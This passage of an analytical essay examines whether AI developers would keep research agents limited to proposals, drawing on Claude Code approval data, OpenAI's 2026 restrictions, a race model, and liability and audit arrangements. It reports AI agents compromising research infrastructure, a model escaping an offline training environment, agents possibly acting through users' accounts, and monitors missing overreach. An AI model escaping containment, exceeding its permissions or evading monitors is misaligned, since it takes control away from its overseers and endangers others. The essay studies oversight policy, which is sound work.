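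The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. But the stakes were no lower late in a session, so they don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%. A researcher who takes half an hour to respond to each of an assistant's five-minute runs would start about 13 runs a day. With four assistants, she would start more than 50.

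Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans probably need correcting more often than commands do, but the difference suggests that people still use their judgement when the question is large enough to have an opinion about. A developer that wants real review should therefore use gated execution, in which people judge whole experiments and software starts the runs.

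Many users stop answering approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that they grant it more freedom as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they learn the product.

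Other users write rules that let Claude run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule. About 5% had exempted every command. Another 43% had exempted a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because Python can run almost any instruction Claude writes. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

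A systems administrator who took part in the 2012 debate over tool AI described routinely giving programs the power to act, with as little human input as possible, once they answered a question reliably. Learning to do this without causing damage had taken long experience and many errors. Another participant replied that a tool becomes an agent only if a person chooses to make it one. The administrator made an exception for programs that improve themselves, and expected system administrators to run any such improvements personally, one at a time. AI developers have since given agents a large part in that work.

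On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It was already the default for Anthropic's staff. A second AI model now checks each risky action, and Claude Code resumes asking the user if that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In the study with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

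That is a strong argument for replacing a person who isn't reading, but a weaker one for replacing a person who is. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that users at businesses that adopted automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes.

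Anthropic dropped the approval requirement because people had stopped reading the requests, and it could fairly say that asking them added little safety. But its comparison counts only the dangerous commands that a person or a program catches. It leaves out the time that a slow approval gives other people to notice a problem.

### OpenAI's restrictions from July to October

OpenAI restricted its research agents several times in 2026 while competing with Anthropic and others. The restrictions controlled where agents could run, which models could run and what they could connect to. Agents still executed code wherever the company allowed them to work, so none of these limits was a proposal-only rule. They are still the best available evidence of what happens to a burdensome restriction inside a leading developer.

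When OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down its training containers, the enclosed software environments where models run code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

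OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

| Restriction | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training containers shut down | 20 July | Service returned with tighter limits |
| Reinforcement learning paused on the latest models meant for release | After the July incident | Resumed after two weeks, except for the largest run, which restarted on 28 August |
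| Astra allowed only in more secure environments | 7 August | Less computing power for Astra, more for other models |
| Live internet barred from frontier training | By 20 September | Still in force in late October |
| Training, evaluation and tool use paused for the most capable models | After 20 September | Ended on 1 October |

The shutdowns and pauses ended within weeks, but OpenAI kept many of the security measures it introduced during them. It now requires stronger isolation for software that models write and closer monitoring of the models' actions. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

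Work also moved to other models. OpenAI's percentages show that the computing power Astra-class models used for this kind of training fell by 59.2% after 7 August. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that fall. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing power before the restriction, the others gained about 50 units and must already have had about 293. The restriction therefore reduced the total by only a little over 2%, from about 393 units to 384.

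Whether that counts as failure depends on the restriction's purpose. OpenAI wanted to keep a model with possibly critical hacking abilities out of weakly protected environments, and moving experiments to less capable models is consistent with that. A proposal-only rule limited to the strongest model would probably also move experiments to weaker agents, so a company that wanted people to run its research would have to restrict every model capable of running it.

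OpenAI's restriction on internet access during training shows how exceptions can create weaknesses. The company had already moved its frontier training to what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where models can practise browsing, when a model found a way out on 20 September. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company then paused training and had teams of agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it had kept some outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

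OpenAI fixed those weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, with live internet access still barred. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI didn't explain what those safeguards would be, so a manager who wants to relax the rule won't have to show that the company has met a published standard. OpenAI also says live internet is unnecessary for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions.

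The company has had similar freedom with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that outside experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack might have been risky enough for the policy to require a pause in development. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the policy. The new version may be stricter, but if a company writes a rule, decides when it applies and can revise it at any time, the rule binds the company only as long as its managers want it to.

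### Two weeks behind, or four months a year

OpenAI slowed down alone, at least in public, although *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that a developer under competition would avoid doing so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause four days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

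But a pause sets a developer back much less than a permanent rule. A developer that stops for two weeks falls at most two weeks behind, and OpenAI lost less because other work continued. The rough ceiling derived earlier from METR's study of Anthropic suggests that a proposal-only rule might slow progress by up to 38%. At that rate, a developer would fall more than four and a half months behind every year. It might be able to explain a two-week delay to its investors as needed to fix a security problem, but it would find it much harder to explain a gap that keeps growing indefinitely.

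Some people inside a company also support restrictions. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so the threat of departures can justify some caution. But these researchers value their agents highly, and some might also leave if a rule took the agents away.

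Anthropic's record is also mixed. It removed a pledge to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, yet paused some of its training environments that summer. The pause is reassuring about how Anthropic responds to an immediate problem, but a proposal-only rule has to hold in the months when no incident prompts managers to act.

Two rivals can also adopt the same restriction without a treaty. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its ban. Only a month earlier, an OpenAI security engineer had complained that people who told the company to just disconnect its models didn't understand how many tools and resources training requires. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had considered a more drastic step, cutting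 data centres off from the internet. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the buildings, and doubted the added safety would justify this for a company acting alone.

OpenAI found a cheaper way to keep the restriction, because models can learn to browse from stored pages and their developers can stay in their offices. The restriction survived because most of the training could continue without what it removed. A proposal-only rule allows no similar substitute for short experiments, because an assistant that ran its own tests, even on a sealed machine, would no longer be proposal-only.

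### Two developers and a lead worth 100

An example with invented numbers shows when a developer would keep the restriction by choice. Two developers have equally good models, and each can either restrict them to proposals or let them run experiments as agents. If only one uses agents, it gains a lead worth 100 and the other loses 100. If both make the same choice, neither has a lead. A developer that uses agents also has a 10% chance of an incident, in which it loses either 300 or 1,500.

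The table gives what one developer can expect from each choice.

| Its choice | Rival restricts | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | −100 |
| Use agents, if an incident costs it 300 | 70 | −30 |
| Use agents, if an incident costs it 1,500 | −50 | −150 |

If an incident causes a loss of 300, the expected loss from using agents is 30, which is less than the 100 at stake in the race, so each developer does better by using agents whatever its rival does. Both use them and expect to lose 30 each, though they would have lost nothing if both had kept the restriction. If an incident causes a loss of 1,500, the expected loss is 150, so each developer does better by keeping the restriction whatever its rival does, and both keep it without needing an agreement. The better choice changes when the loss from an incident reaches 1,000.

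Real developers don't know these numbers and may disagree about them. A developer that puts the chance of an incident at 3% expects to lose only 45 even when an incident costs 1,500, and will use agents. The value of the lead matters just as much. Karnofsky expected the first group with a powerful system to gain a decisive advantage. If that made the lead worth 1,000, an incident would have to cost more than 10,000 for the developer to keep the restriction. A company that owned only 5,000 couldn't pay that much, so the threat of having to pay it wouldn't change its decision.

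### What liability, audits and agreements would change

Suppose an incident does 1,500 of harm, of which the developer bears 300 and strangers bear 1,200. The developer will use agents, even though the expected harm of 150 is greater than what it stands to gain. Liability can correct this by making the developer pay for the strangers' losses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, in its lawsuit, blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state wins, OpenAI and its competitors will have to expect to pay for more of the harm an incident causes.

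Liability works only if somebody traces the harm to the developer. If investigators trace half of all incidents, the developer's average cost is 900, and it still prefers agents. They would have to trace at least 59% to make the restriction worth keeping. Audits strengthen liability because assessors who can read a company's logs are more likely to find an incident that the company missed or kept quiet about.

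Audits alone would help less, because with a loss of 300, a developer that knew its rival was keeping the restriction would gain 70 by dropping its own. The two would need an agreement with a penalty greater than 70 for breaking it, or greater than 140 if an audit had only an even chance of detecting the breach. Both would have good reason to sign, since each would move from an expected loss of 30 to zero. But a third developer that stayed outside the agreement could still use agents and take the lead from both.

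Liability might not lead to a proposal-only rule, however, because developers can choose other precautions. Suppose that better isolation and approval for risky steps cut the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%, and that the delay they cause reduces the value of the lead from 100 to 80. If an incident costs 1,500, the expected loss is 30. A developer whose rival restricts its AI to proposals would then expect to gain 50 from using agents under those controls and nothing from keeping its own restriction. Stronger liability would therefore push it to adopt the controls and keep using agents.

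This is close to what OpenAI did after July, when it added heavier monitoring and isolation and let its agents continue. To keep a proposal-only rule, a developer would have to believe that these controls leave far more danger than having humans carry out the proposals. It might believe that about a model capable of defeating its monitors, but is less likely to about the ordinary agents that do most of the work.

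### A letter, an accord and four assessors

Axios reports that all the frontier AI companies have signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A shared commitment could help if each company declined to restrict its agents only because it feared the others wouldn't restrict theirs. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained pacing as giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay, so a company can support the letter and still believe that its own agents already meet the standard. In the example above, the letter would not change the 100 or the 300 unless a company that broke it lost customers or staff because of the damage to its reputation.

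Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he called for coordination among the companies and cooperation between governments. Anthropic could adopt only the first proposal on its own, and it promised to give evaluators the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on 12 September. The evaluators could provide the inspection that an agreement needs, but the coordination that would reduce the pressure to race depends on other companies and governments.

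Later that month, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. OpenAI says that under the accord it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and in November it named the four organisations that would carry out the first ones. Such an assessment could find that agents need better controls, but it wouldn't require a company to stop using agents.

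The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to test, among other things, whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work against the company's intentions and whether the company would detect it if they did. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

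The assessors do get access to unreleased models, but less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

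The terms for publication matter as much as access. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material limits its conclusions, so readers could at least tell that something was missing.

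Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a start, but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a proposal-only rule, compliance is the most important thing to check. An assessor would need a list of every experiment, the account that started it and the exemptions in force. Sharing this list would reveal fewer trade secrets than sharing training methods, so a company might be more willing to do it.

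Even that list could be wrong if agents can act through their users' accounts. During their pilot review in July and August, METR and Redwood found a possible way for OpenAI's agents to do this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The records might then list a run under a researcher's name when an agent had started it. That two visiting researchers found a problem affecting who can be held responsible for a run is a good argument for outside review.

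The pilot also shows how competition can limit the inspections meant to restrain it. AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The two organisations let OpenAI remove sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier reviews, they couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. A rival deciding whether to keep its own restriction would therefore have to rely on a summary that OpenAI could edit.

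### What the law might require

A legal requirement could bind developers that would never sign a voluntary agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports the bill, it would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. As described there, the bill would not require people to carry out the experiments that AI systems propose, so a company could let agents run all its research as long as it could stop them.

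OpenAI has instead called for AI companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would help regulators and rivals see how much work each company had handed over to AI, but the company could still hand over more.

Lawmakers who wanted people to execute AI-proposed research would have to define what a person must do. If the law required only that someone start every run, a company could comply by having a junior employee press a key for each one. Requiring the employee to understand each experiment would come closer to the law's purpose, but an inspector would have to find out what she understood, and Anthropic's approval records couldn't show that even for a single command.
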